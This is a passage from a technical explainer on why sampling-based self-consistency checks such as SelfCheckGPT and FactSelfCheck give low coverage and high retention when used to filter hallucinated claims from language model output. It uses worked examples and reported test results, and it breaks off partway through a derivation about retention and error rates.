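# Why sampling-based self-consistency checks give low and unstable coverage as filters for hallucinated claims

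## Claims, filters, coverage and retention

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that sometimes contains falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Sampling-based checks, one family of methods for catching them, put the same question to the model several times and treat the statements that recur as reliable. A developer can turn such a check into a factuality filter, which deletes the statements that recur too seldom and returns the rest. In tests, these filters delete little, and the text they return often still contains at least one false statement. How often this happens varies by subject. Stating this result exactly requires a few terms, chiefly two measures called coverage and retention. The same filter can score high on one and low on the other.

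### Hallucinated claims

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Calling a statement false requires something to compare it with. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) therefore defines hallucination as output that implies false claims, as judged against a chosen reference. In experiments, the reference may be a Wikipedia article, the answer supplied with a benchmark question or an expert's judgement.

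A long response is rarely all true or all false, so researchers judge it piece by piece. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) divided biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. From here on, "claim" means a unit of this kind, a short statement from a longer response that a judge can call true or false on its own.

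Another language model usually does the splitting. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced this kind of filter in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to break each response into small, independent claims without adding information. One of their examples is a sentence about Abraham Lincoln that wrongly says he was born in Idaho. Splitting it separates his birthplace from his office and from what he was best known for, so a filter can delete the error and keep the rest.

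A fragment such as "he moved there in 1831" is unclear without its context. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) therefore pairs decomposition, which divides a sentence into single facts, with decontextualization, which rewrites each fact so that a reader can understand it without the original text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) sets three tests for a splitter: the text must entail every extracted claim, the splitter must leave out nothing checkable, and each claim must keep the context on which its verdict depends. Failures at this stage affect the filter too. For example, a false claim that the splitter drops is never scored or counted.

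The number of claims in a response depends on the kind of text. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,000 responses from each of three datasets. Short biographies contained about 27 claims each, answers to medical questions about 17, and answers to questions written by experts in various fields about six.

To test a filter, researchers also need a true-or-false label for each claim, and the labels contain mistakes. When Min and colleagues had pairs of annotators label a tenth of their data, the pairs agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the model that wrote the text. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in earlier crowd-sourced labels that they labelled 50 responses per dataset themselves, using Google. Any measure of whether a whole response is free of error is sensitive to labelling mistakes, since one wrong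 label among 27 can change the result.

### Sampling and thresholds

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a number $z_i$ for every possible next token $i$ and converts these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest $z_i$. By convention, the program always takes that token when the temperature is exactly zero, so repeated runs give the same text, or almost the same. At a temperature of 1, less likely tokens still have a meaningful chance of being drawn, and two runs on the same prompt can diverge at any step. Mohri and Hashimoto drew five extra responses per prompt at temperature 1.0. They used temperature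 0.0 for splitting responses and comparing texts, where variety doesn't help.

Sampling-based checks rely on this variety. If a model has learned a fact well, most of its probability should be on that fact, and most samples should repeat it. If the model is guessing, its probability should be spread over more answers. A birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, and DeepSeek-V3's three guesses were three different wrong dates. The check gives each claim a recurrence score, which is the share of sampled responses that support it, though methods differ in how they decide what counts as support.

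A threshold turns the scores into a filter. Write $C$ for the claims in a response, $s(c)$ for the score of claim $c$, and $t$ for the threshold. The filter keeps the set

$$K = \{c \in C : s(c) \ge t\}$$

and deletes everything else. Noh and colleagues give 0.5 as an example of a threshold. In Mohri and Hashimoto's version GPT-4 then merges the surviving claims back into ordinary prose. Raising $t$ can only remove claims. The filter never corrects a false claim or supplies a missing one, so its output can be no more informative than the response it started from.

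### Three measures

Suppose a filter has processed $n$ responses. For response $i$, let $C_i$ be all its claims, $K_i$ the claims the filter kept, and $A_i$ the claims that are true.

**Coverage** is the share of filtered responses that contain no false claim:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[K_i \subseteq A_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A response scores 0 whether it has one false claim left in it or ten.

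**Retention** is the average share of a response's claims that the filter keeps:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|K_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Noh and colleagues use coverage as the measure of a filter's safety and retention as the measure of its usefulness. But retention is a rough guide to usefulness because it counts false claims along with true ones, so letting an error through raises a filter's retention.

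**Claim precision** is the share of kept claims that are true, over all responses together:

$$\text{claim precision} = \frac{\sum_i |K_i \cap A_i|}{\sum_i |K_i|}$$

Min and colleagues proposed a closely related score. It averages the share of supported claims per response and excludes prompts that the model declined to answer.

An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. Responses A, B and C contain five claims each. The model answered each prompt five more times, so a score of 0.8 means that four of those five samples support the claim.

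| Response | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Claim 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, true | 1.0, true | 0.8, true | 0.8, true | 0.6, true |
| B | 1.0, true | 1.0, true | 0.8, true | 0.6, **false** | 0.2, **false** |
| C | 1.0, true | 1.0, true | 0.8, true | 0.8, **false** | 0.6, true |

With the threshold at 0.5, the filter correctly deletes one of the fifteen claims, the last one in B. Retention is the average of 5/5, 4/5 and 5/5, or 93%. Of the 14 claims left, 12 are true, so claim precision is 86%. But B and C each still contain a false claim. Only A has none, so coverage is one in three.

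Coverage was also one in three before the filter ran. The filter removed a falsehood and raised claim precision from 80% to 86%, yet the number of responses that a reader could trust from end to end did not change, because B had a second false claim. Other thresholds give other results:

| Threshold | Claims kept in A, B, C | Retention | Claim precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 80% | 33% |
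| 0.5 | 5, 4, 5 | 93% | 86% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 4, 3, 4 | 73% | 91% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 2, 2, 2 | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| above 1.0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | undefined | 100% |

These numbers are favorable to the filter, since no false claim recurs in all five samples. Even so, full coverage requires a threshold above 0.8, which removes six of the twelve true claims because only the other six have a perfect score.

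### Empty responses

The last row of the table follows from the definition of coverage. A response with no claims left contains no false claim, so it counts as covered. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee depends on this convention because it requires that some threshold always be strict enough to make a response acceptable, and only deleting every claim is certain to do that. In one of their examples, GPT-4 wrote a short biography of a Colombian high jumper, with a birth date, a gold medal and a personal best of 2.31 metres. The filter deleted every claim, and the reader got a sentence expressing uncertainty and recommending a search engine.

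Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, point out that the convention can inflate scores when a filter removes many claims. They therefore also report the share of responses that keep at least one claim, and coverage among those responses alone. The two coverage figures can differ greatly. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a filter on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using retrieved documents. At their strictest setting, 97.2% of responses to one set of questions passed, but only 10.8% of responses had any content. Of those, 78.5% were free of unsupported claims. This last figure is uncertain because each test run had 30 questions and so only about three non-empty answers, but it is clear that the filter left most responses empty.

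Retention has the opposite defect, because a filter that deletes nothing scores 100% however many hallucinated claims the text contains. Coverage and retention are therefore not very informative unless they are reported together.

### Another meaning of "coverage"

Many papers use "coverage" for the share of questions that get an answer. The usage comes from selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the probability of answering and also calls it "participation". *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) pairs it with "risk", the share of those answers that are wrong. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report that coverage on trivia questions rose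 from 20.2% to 30.9%, meaning that their system answered more questions.

A system that never answers has zero coverage as Terven and colleagues use the term, while a filter that deletes every claim has 100% coverage under the formula above. Rehman and Yeh's filter belongs to the same family as Mohri and Hashimoto's, but they use "response coverage" for the share of non-empty answers. Here, "coverage" means the share of filtered responses that contain no false claim, unless stated otherwise.

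### What a strict target demands

A strict target requires coverage of 90% or more. Papers write the target as $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, so $\alpha$ is 0.10 for a 90% target and 0.05 for a 95% target. At 95%, no more than one response in twenty may contain a false claim, however many claims each response makes. Developers can try to meet such a target with conformal filtering, which sets the threshold using labelled examples.

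Rehman and Yeh warn against reading the target as the share of true claims within a response. In an example from Noh and colleagues, a model compared the antidepressant amitriptyline with the anxiety medicine alprazolam in 21 claims. The labels mark 19 of them, just over 90%, as true. The two false claims are that amitriptyline is not used for anxiety disorders and that confusion is not a typical side effect. The response fails unless the filter removes both.

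Mohri and Hashimoto also define a weaker standard, in which only a set fraction of the kept claims must be true. They tried 70% for biographies but found the gains small. The all-or-nothing standard can fairly be criticized for treating a wrong middle name and a wrong dose alike. It is easier to defend in medicine and law, where a patient or client may act on a single sentence and has no way to tell which sentence is false. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that one fabricated claim in such settings can be enough to do serious harm.

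Sampling-based filters appeal to developers because they don't need a collection of trusted documents, which may not exist for a given question or may be expensive to maintain and search. They also don't need access to the model's internals, so they suit commercial models that outsiders can use only by sending prompts and reading replies.

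## How repeated samples become a score for each claim

Sampling-based checks developed from a method for improving language models' answers to reasoning problems. That method only had to count matching answers. In longer texts, a sampled response may word a claim differently or not mention it, so a check also needs a rule for what counts as agreement. This rule strongly affects how many claims a filter keeps.

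### Voting on answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, worked with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers usually took one response per question, using the most probable token at every step. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 responses instead and chose the final answer that occurred most often. If $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the answers from $m$ samples, the method returns

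$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

In one example, two samples use different reasoning to reach the correct income from selling eggs, $18, while a third makes a mistake. Voting across samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

The method relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for the response, adjusted for length. Accuracy was 74.1%, no better than with equal votes, because the model assigned right and wrong solutions about the same probability.

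The formula only works with answers from a fixed set, so that a program can check whether two of them match. Wang and colleagues suggested that the idea could extend to open-ended text, given a good way to check whether two texts agree or contradict each other.

Open-ended text differs from a maths problem in another way. Every sampled solution to a maths problem answers the same question, so a sample that doesn't answer 18 gives some other number. Five sampled biographies of one person may each include different facts. If four of them leave out a prize, they don't contradict the claim that the person won it. Voting also has to find only the best answer available, whereas a filter has to decide whether each claim is good enough to keep.

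### SelfCheckGPT

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) applied the idea to whole passages, assuming that known facts recur across samples while invented ones vary. In their example, a model is likely to continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer", but it may continue "John Smith is a" with any of many professions.

This argument links recurrence to the model's confidence, and to truth only if the model's confident claims are mostly true. It also applies only to a single point in a sentence the model has already begun. A model that would reliably complete a sentence about a fact correctly may still leave that fact out of most of its samples.

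SelfCheckGPT generates one main response at temperature 0, then draws 20 more at temperature 1.0. It gives each sentence of the main response a score near 0 if the samples agree with it and near 1 if they don't, which is the opposite direction to a recurrence score. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of computing the SelfCheckGPT score.

Three of the five compare wording or answers. The BERTScore version uses a standard measure of text similarity to find the sentence in each sample that most resembles the one under test, then averages these similarities and subtracts the average from 1. This seems a poor fit for factual errors, since two sentences that differ only in a date are very similar. The question-answering version writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, answers them once from the main response and once from each sample, and measures how often the answers differ.

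The n-gram version counts how often words or short word sequences occur across the samples and the main response. Its most successful form scores a sentence by its rarest word. If a surname appears in the main response but almost never in the samples, the sentence containing it gets a bad score. This crude rule was better at finding non-factual sentences than the BERTScore and question-answering versions.

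The two most accurate versions ask more directly whether a sample supports a sentence. One uses an entailment model, a relatively small language model trained to classify the relation between two texts. Its three classes are entailment (the first text implies the second), contradiction and neutral. SelfCheckGPT gives it a sample $S^n$ and a sentence $r_i$ and uses only two of its raw outputs, $z_e$ for entailment and $z_c$ for contradiction:

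$$P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}$$

The sentence's score is the average of this probability over the $N$ samples. The formula leaves out the neutral class, so an unrelated sample still gets a number between 0 and 1. An example on the model's Hugging Face page pairs "Kyle Walker has a personal issue" with a news sentence about the footballer staying on as Manchester City captain after reports about his private life. The model returns 0.708 for entailment and 0.292 for contradiction, with no neutral score to indicate that the texts may be about different things.

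The prompt version puts the question to a large language model. It supplies a sample as context and asks, "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1. Any other output, which the paper labels N/A, counts as 0.5. With $x_i^n$ for the value from sample $n$, the score is

$$S_{\text{prompt}}(i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

The label N/A covers only replies that are neither yes nor no, and GPT-3 answered yes or no 98% of the time. If a sample doesn't mention the fact in question, the correct reply is no, not N/A, so the sentence gets the same penalty as if the sample had contradicted it.

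### From sentences to claims

Manakul and colleagues acknowledged that a single sentence can contain both true and false information. Later methods therefore score claims. For a claim $c$ and sampled responses $R^1, \dots, R^N$, the recurrence score is

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[R^k \Rightarrow c]$$

where $R^k \Rightarrow c$ means that the sample entails the claim. Papers also call this a frequency score or a consistency score. The formula needs a checker, the model or rule that decides whether a sample supports or contradicts a claim, and most methods use a language model for this. If the checker in SelfCheckGPT's prompt version always replies yes or no, that version's score is exactly $1 - s(c)$, computed for a sentence instead of a claim.

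*IUQ* (2026) still starts with this formula, then adjusts the result for what came earlier in the response. It treats a claim as more suspect if it follows unfaithful ones, and the effect fades exponentially with distance.

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to check each claim against their five samples. They describe their frequency score as the number of samples in which a claim appears, but their prompt tells GPT-4 to mark a sample 1 if it supports the claim, 0 if it is unrelated, and −1 if it contradicts the claim. The marks add up to a total between −5 and 5, and each contradiction cancels out one supporting sample.

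When the score is a share of five samples, it can take only six values, so many claims in a long response get the same score. Mohri and Hashimoto broke ties with a confidence rating that GPT-4 gave each claim when it split up the response. Their prompt defined 1 as an obvious fact, such as the earth being round, and 0 as something very obscure, such as the birthday of a person who isn't notable. The rating therefore favors well-known facts over obscure ones, whether or not the obscure ones are true.

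Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, break a response into facts with three parts, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). A set of such triples forms a knowledge graph, in which people and things are the points and relations are the links between them. A language model first lists the entities and relations in the main response and then extracts triples from each of its sentences. When it extracts triples from the samples, it works from the same lists, so that the same fact is more likely to come out in the same form each time. For a fact $f$ and a set of samples $S$, where $KG_s$ is the graph from sample $s$, the simplest score is

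$$H(f) = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}[f \in KG_s]$$

The first version of FactSelfCheck scores a fact as one minus the share of samples whose graphs contain it. This requires an exact match, so a sample that describes Smith as a band's singer may not count as support for the claim that Smith is a member of the band. Sawczyn and colleagues therefore added a version in which a language model judges whether each sample's graph supports the fact. A third version, FactSelfCheck-Text, has the model compare the fact with each sample's text instead of its graph. Both model-based versions score a sample 0 if the model judges that it supports the fact and 1 if not, then average the scores, ignoring invalid replies.

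### Facts that a sample leaves out

In all three FactSelfCheck versions, a sample that omits a fact counts against it, just as in SelfCheckGPT's prompt version. Other methods treat omission differently. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, set out three ways of turning a checker's output into a score. Suppose that a sample barely touches on a claim, and that the checker gives a 1% probability of entailment ($p_e$), 96% of neutral and 3% of contradiction ($p_c$). The scores differ widely, with higher values meaning that the claim looks safer:

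| Rule | Formula | Score in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | $p_e$ | 0.01 |
| Non-contradiction | $1 - p_c$ | 0.97 |
| Contrasted entailment | $p_e / (p_e + p_c)$ | 0.25 |

If all samples were like this one and the threshold were 0.5, a filter would delete the claim under the entailment rule and keep it under the non-contradiction rule. SelfCheckGPT's entailment version uses contrasted entailment, with the scale reversed. Here, the contrasted entailment score depends on the ratio of two very small probabilities. If the checker had assigned 3% to entailment and 1% to contradiction, the score would have been 0.75 instead of 0.25, even though the checker would still have assigned a 96% probability to the sample having no bearing on the claim.

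A filter that deletes only contradicted claims has high retention because it keeps whatever the other samples never mention. This includes both true details that the model seldom includes and invented ones. A claim is contradicted only if another sample addresses the same point and gives a different answer. This is likely for a birth date, which most biographies include, but much less likely for an anecdote.

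A filter that requires support removes such an anecdote, because an invention that appears once has a recurrence score near zero. But it also removes true details that appear once. Each sample can include only some of the facts the model has learned, so the more detail a response contains, the more of it the filter is likely to delete.

Another approach is to make every sample address the claim, as in the original voting method. Bouchard and colleagues describe methods that do this by having a language model turn each claim into a question and then comparing several fresh answers. A claim about a bridge's architect, for example, becomes "Who designed the bridge?" They trace these methods to earlier work on semantic entropy. In their tests across several models and datasets, however, directly comparing claims with full sampled responses worked as well as or better than the more complex methods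 for scoring claims, so removing the ambiguity caused by omissions did not produce a clear overall gain.

### Four claims and five samples

An invented example shows what each rule can and cannot do. A model describes an old stone bridge and makes four claims. The first, that the bridge crosses the River Arle, is true and well known. The second, that a flood damaged its east arch in 1911, is true but seldom mentioned. The third, that Thomas Hale designed it, is false, and the model guessed it. The fourth, that it is the oldest bridge in the county, is also false, but many websites repeat it and the model has learned it.

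The model then answers the same prompt five more times. All five samples include the river and the oldest-bridge claim. One mentions the flood, and the other four leave it out. One sample names Hale, while each of the others names a different architect. With a perfect checker, the results are:

| Claim | Truth | Samples that support / omit / contradict | Share supporting | Share not contradicting | Sum of marks |
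|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the Arle | true | 5 / 0 / 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Flood damage in 1911 | true | 1 / 4 / 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Designed by Hale | **false** | 1 / 0 / 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −3 |
| Oldest in the county | **false** | 5 / 0 / 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5 |

If the score is the share of supporting samples, a threshold of 0.2 or lower keeps all four claims. A threshold above 0.2 and up to 1.0 keeps the true river claim and the false oldest-bridge claim, and a threshold above 1.0 removes all four. The filter therefore can't keep the flood claim without also keeping the Hale claim, or remove the oldest-bridge claim without also removing the river claim.

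At a threshold of 0.5, counting only contradictions removes the Hale claim and keeps the flood claim, so the filter retains three of the four claims instead of two, and claim precision rises from one half to two thirds. The response still contains a false claim, so it counts as a failure under either rule. Adding Mohri and Hashimoto's marks also separates the flood claim from the Hale claim, with scores of 1 and −3, and gives the river and oldest-bridge claims 5 each.

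The contradiction rule's success with the flood depends on the kind of falsehood in the example. Suppose the response also included an invented story about builders finding Roman coins in the foundations, and none of the samples mentioned coins. No sample would contradict the story, so the contradiction rule would score it 1.0 and keep it, while the support rule would score it 0 and remove it.

The river claim and the oldest-bridge claim have identical records, so a score computed from those records alone will be the same for both. A better checker would not change this, since the example already assumes a perfect one. More samples would not help either if they followed the same pattern.

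### Scores from a graph

In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) looked for more information in the same samples. They merge the claims from several responses into one list without duplicates, then draw a graph whose points are the responses and the claims, linking each response to the claims it entails. The number of links at a claim is its degree centrality, the simplest measure of how central a point is. Dividing this number by the number of responses gives the recurrence score.

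Other centrality measures take account of the rest of the graph. Betweenness is the fraction of shortest paths between other points that run through a claim. Eigenvector centrality and PageRank, the measure known from web search, rate a point more highly if its neighbors are themselves important. Closeness depends on the distance to every other point. In a connected graph with $|V|$ points, where $d(v,u)$ is the number of links on the shortest path from $v$ to $u$, it is

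$$C(v) = \frac{|V| - 1}{\sum_{u} d(v,u)}$$

Closeness ranked claims best in tests by Jiang and colleagues, who compared the scores using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. For biographies by GPT-3.5 with five responses per person, recurrence reached 0.835 and closeness 0.892; for GPT-4, the figures were 0.812 and 0.843. Betweenness and eigenvector centrality did worse than plain recurrence for both models. Adding the model's stated confidence to recurrence, which breaks many ties, raised the GPT-3.5 figure to 0.870, so some of closeness's advantage probably comes from its finer scale.

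Jiang and colleagues explain the result this way: false claims tend to lie further from other claims because fewer responses contain them and they appear less often alongside the majority of claims. The bridge example shows how this works and how indirect the evidence is. The graph of its five samples has eight claims, the original four and the four other architects. The flood shares a sample with one of those architects and scores 12/35, or 0.34, while Hale scores 12/37, or 0.32. The true claim about the flood now ranks above the false one about Hale, but only because the flood's sample contains one more claim. The false architect in that sample also scores 0.34.

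The river claim and the oldest-bridge claim each score 12/19, or 0.63. Both are linked to all five samples, so swapping them leaves the graph unchanged. Any measure computed only from the links therefore gives them the same value.

Bouchard and colleagues included graph measures in their comparison and found that simple claim-response entailment was at least as good. They left out eigenvector centrality and added two measures that Jiang and colleagues had not tried, so the two studies compared slightly different methods. The benefit of a graph over a plain count seems to depend on the models, datasets and scoring details.

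### Rankings instead of coverage

The papers that introduced these scores mostly tested whether false statements rank below true ones. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and had annotators label all 1,908 sentences. The annotators found major inaccuracies in 39.9% of the sentences, minor ones in 33.1%, and none in 27.0%.

The main measure, AUC-PR, is the area under a curve of precision against recall. At each point in a list of sentences sorted from most to least suspicious, precision is the share of sentences so far that are non-factual, and recall is the share of all non-factual sentences found so far. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores roughly the percentage of non-factual sentences, here 72.96. SelfCheckGPT's prompt version scored 93.42 and its entailment version 92.50, so the sentences ranked most suspicious were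 nearly always non-factual.

A filter depends more on the other end of the list, because it returns the sentences that look safest. When Manakul and colleagues measured how well the scores identified factual sentences, the prompt version scored 67.09, against 27.04 for random ranking. That is a large improvement, but many non-factual sentences still ranked among the apparently safe ones. In a harder test, they excluded entirely hallucinated passages and looked only for sentences with major inaccuracies. The prompt version scored 53.19, against 29.72 for random ranking.

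They also averaged the sentence scores in each passage. These averages had a correlation of 0.78 with the averaged human labels, where 1 would be perfect. This measures how well the method separates better passages from worse ones. A passage with one false sentence in ten has a good average, but it would count as a failure in a measure of coverage.

Sawczyn and colleagues used the same passages and a second dataset, FavaMultiSamples, which covers a wider range of questions. At ranking sentences from the GPT-3 passages, FactSelfCheck-Text scored 92.45, slightly below the 93.60 of SelfCheckGPT's prompt version with the same language model. On FavaMultiSamples, the exact-match graph version scored higher, with 48.52 against 46.91 and a random baseline of 21.70. But it was the weakest FactSelfCheck version on the GPT-3 passages, so no single way of matching facts was best on both datasets.

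To test scoring on individual facts, GPT-4o labelled 5,488 facts by comparing them with Wikipedia biographies. FactSelfCheck-Text reached 93.41 on these facts, SelfCheckGPT reached 86.18, and random scores reached 65.79. Sawczyn and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors FactSelfCheck, because SelfCheckGPT's score for each fact was only the average of its scores for the sentences containing that fact.

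Jiang and colleagues explicitly chose classification metrics over measures of calibration or coverage. They also built a filter and reported that, at 95% precision, closeness let it produce 70% more true claims than the best alternative. But that precision is averaged over claims, so it doesn't show how many responses were free of error.

Noh and colleagues later ran SelfCheckGPT and FactSelfCheck as filters and measured their coverage. They drew samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but GPT-3.5-Turbo had written the biographies and medical answers being checked. In those cases, the scores reflect agreement between two models, which is not quite the self-consistency that the original methods were designed to measure.

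Sawczyn and colleagues also tested whether scores for facts help correct a text. They gave GPT-4o the GPT-3 passages and asked it to fix the errors from its own knowledge. In the first condition, it received only the passage and the original prompt. The second condition added a list of sentences that SelfCheckGPT had flagged, and the third instead added a list of facts that FactSelfCheck had flagged. GPT-4o then judged each corrected sentence against the person's Wikipedia biography.

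With no list of flagged items, 23% of the sentences were factual after correction. The share was 25% with flagged sentences and 31% with flagged facts. Sawczyn and colleagues report these as relative gains of 10.6% and 35.5%. The larger gain is about eight percentage points, and 64% of the sentences were still non-factual. Both methods used thresholds chosen to work best on these same passages, so the gains might be smaller on new text. The advantage of flagging facts makes sense, because a flagged sentence may contain several facts and the model correcting it has to guess which of them is wrong.

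## High retention with low coverage in tests, and the arithmetic behind it

Noh and colleagues tested sampling-based checks as filters and measured both coverage and retention. The checks kept most claims, and the filtered text often still contained a false one, especially in biographies. Much of this follows from arithmetic, since a long response has many chances to contain an error, and a filter that deletes three claims in a hundred can remove at most three false ones.

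### The comparison

The test used two datasets that Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) built for *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. MedLFQA consists of answers to medical questions from the benchmark of the same name, and WikiBio consists of short biographies of people whose names came from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and biographies, GPT-4o split them into claims, and a language model then labelled each claim.

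Noh and colleagues drew 2,000 responses from each dataset and used 500 as the test set. They used the other 1,500 to set thresholds, with a target of 90% coverage, for their own filter, MACI, which combines truth ratings from three language models. The sampling-based checks had no calibration step, only a threshold such as 0.5.

| Filter | Medical answers: coverage | Medical answers: retention | Biographies: coverage | Biographies: retention |
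|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 56% | 97% | 12% | 97% |
| FactSelfCheck, text version | 63% | 85% | 33% | 77% |
| FactSelfCheck, graph version | 64% | 88% | 37% | 70% |
| MACI, 90% target | 90% | 50% | 90% | 25% |

SelfCheckGPT left the responses almost intact, and seven in eight biographies still contained a false claim. FactSelfCheck deleted more and did better, but nearly two thirds of its biographies still contained one. With 500 test responses, the margin of error is about plus or minus three percentage points for the 12% figure and four for the larger figures. The two FactSelfCheck versions are therefore practically tied on medical answers.

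One medical answer explains the difference between arthritis and reactive arthritis, a joint disease that follows an infection elsewhere in the body. Two of the answer's approximately twenty claims are labeled false: that reactive arthritis causes joint stiffness and that it causes fatigue. The graph version of FactSelfCheck kept most of the answer, including at least one of these two claims, so the answer counted as a failure.

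### Coverage and the number of claims

Suppose that a filtered response contains $m$ claims, and that each is true with probability $q$, whatever happens with the others. The probability that all of them are true is $q$ multiplied by itself $m$ times, so

$$\text{coverage} = q^m$$

The table gives the result for responses of 6, 17 and 26 claims. Before filtering, the expert-question answers that Noh and colleagues used averaged about 6 claims, and the medical answers about 17. An average biography had about 26 claims left after filtering with SelfCheckGPT.

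| Probability that a claim is true | 6 claims | 17 claims | 26 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 17% | 6% |
| 95% | 74% | 42% | 26% |
| 99% | 94% | 84% | 77% |
| 99.6% | 98% | 93% | 90% |

A coverage of 12% with 26 claims per biography gives $q = 0.12^{1/26}$, or about 92%. A filter can therefore return biographies in which 92% of the claims are true and still leave an error in seven out of eight biographies. To reach 90% coverage at the same length, $q$ would have to be about 99.6%. The error rate would have to fall by a factor of about 20, from one false claim in 13 to one in 250.

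SelfCheckGPT kept about 16 claims per medical answer, so its 56% coverage there corresponds to a claim precision of 96.5%. If these answers had been as long as the biographies and just as accurate as they are now, their coverage would have been about 40%. Length therefore accounts for roughly 16 of the 44 percentage points separating the two datasets' coverage, and the biographies' lower accuracy accounts for the rest.

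These figures are not measurements of claim precision. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every claim is equally likely to be true, and that all responses are equally long. In reality errors cluster, because a model knows much more about some people than about others. Let $q_i$ be the precision for person $i$, and keep $m$ the same for everyone. Because $x^m$ is a convex function, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average:

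$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^m \;\ge\; \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)^m$$

The left side is coverage. If coverage is 12%, average precision can be at most 92%, but it can be much lower. Suppose the model makes no errors about 12% of the people, and only 60% of its claims about the rest, who are more obscure, are true. Coverage is still 12%, since a biography of an obscure person almost certainly contains an error, but claim precision is only 65%.

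If every response has 26 claims, precision could be higher than 92% only if errors were spread unusually evenly. The maximum is 96.6%, reached when each failing biography contains exactly one false claim. Precision could exceed this maximum if biographies varied in length and the longest were the most accurate, because a larger share of all claims would then be true.

Clustering also makes a strict target easier to reach than the formula suggests. If a model made all its errors in one biography out of ten, it would have 90% coverage. If 60% of the claims in those biographies were true, its overall claim precision would be 96%, well below the 99.6% the formula gives. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why coverage is so much lower than claim precision than for calculating the exact precision a developer needs.

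A filter can also raise coverage without any skill, because deleting claims at random leaves fewer that could be false. SelfCheckGPT left about 26 claims in a biography, and the graph version of FactSelfCheck left about 19. If errors were independent, randomly cutting SelfCheckGPT's output to 19 claims would raise coverage from 12% to about 22%. The graph version reached 37%, so its scores did help it choose what to delete. The evidence of skill is weaker on the medical answers, where the text version reached 63% and random deletion to the same length would give about 60%, a difference within the margin of error.

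### What a retention of 97% allows

Retention sets a limit on how many false claims a filter can have caught. Let $\rho$ be the share of all claims that are true. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of true claims that the filter keeps, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of false claims that it keeps. Then

$$\text{retention} = \rho \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\rho)\cdot \text{FPR}$$

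Noh and colleagues use this identity in designing MACI. The identity uses retention over all claims together, whereas they report retention averaged over responses. The two values are nearly equal if responses are of similar length.

If 20% of claims are false, SelfCheckGPT's figures give

$$0.97 = 0.8 \cdot \text{TPR} + 0.2 \cdot \text{FPR}$$

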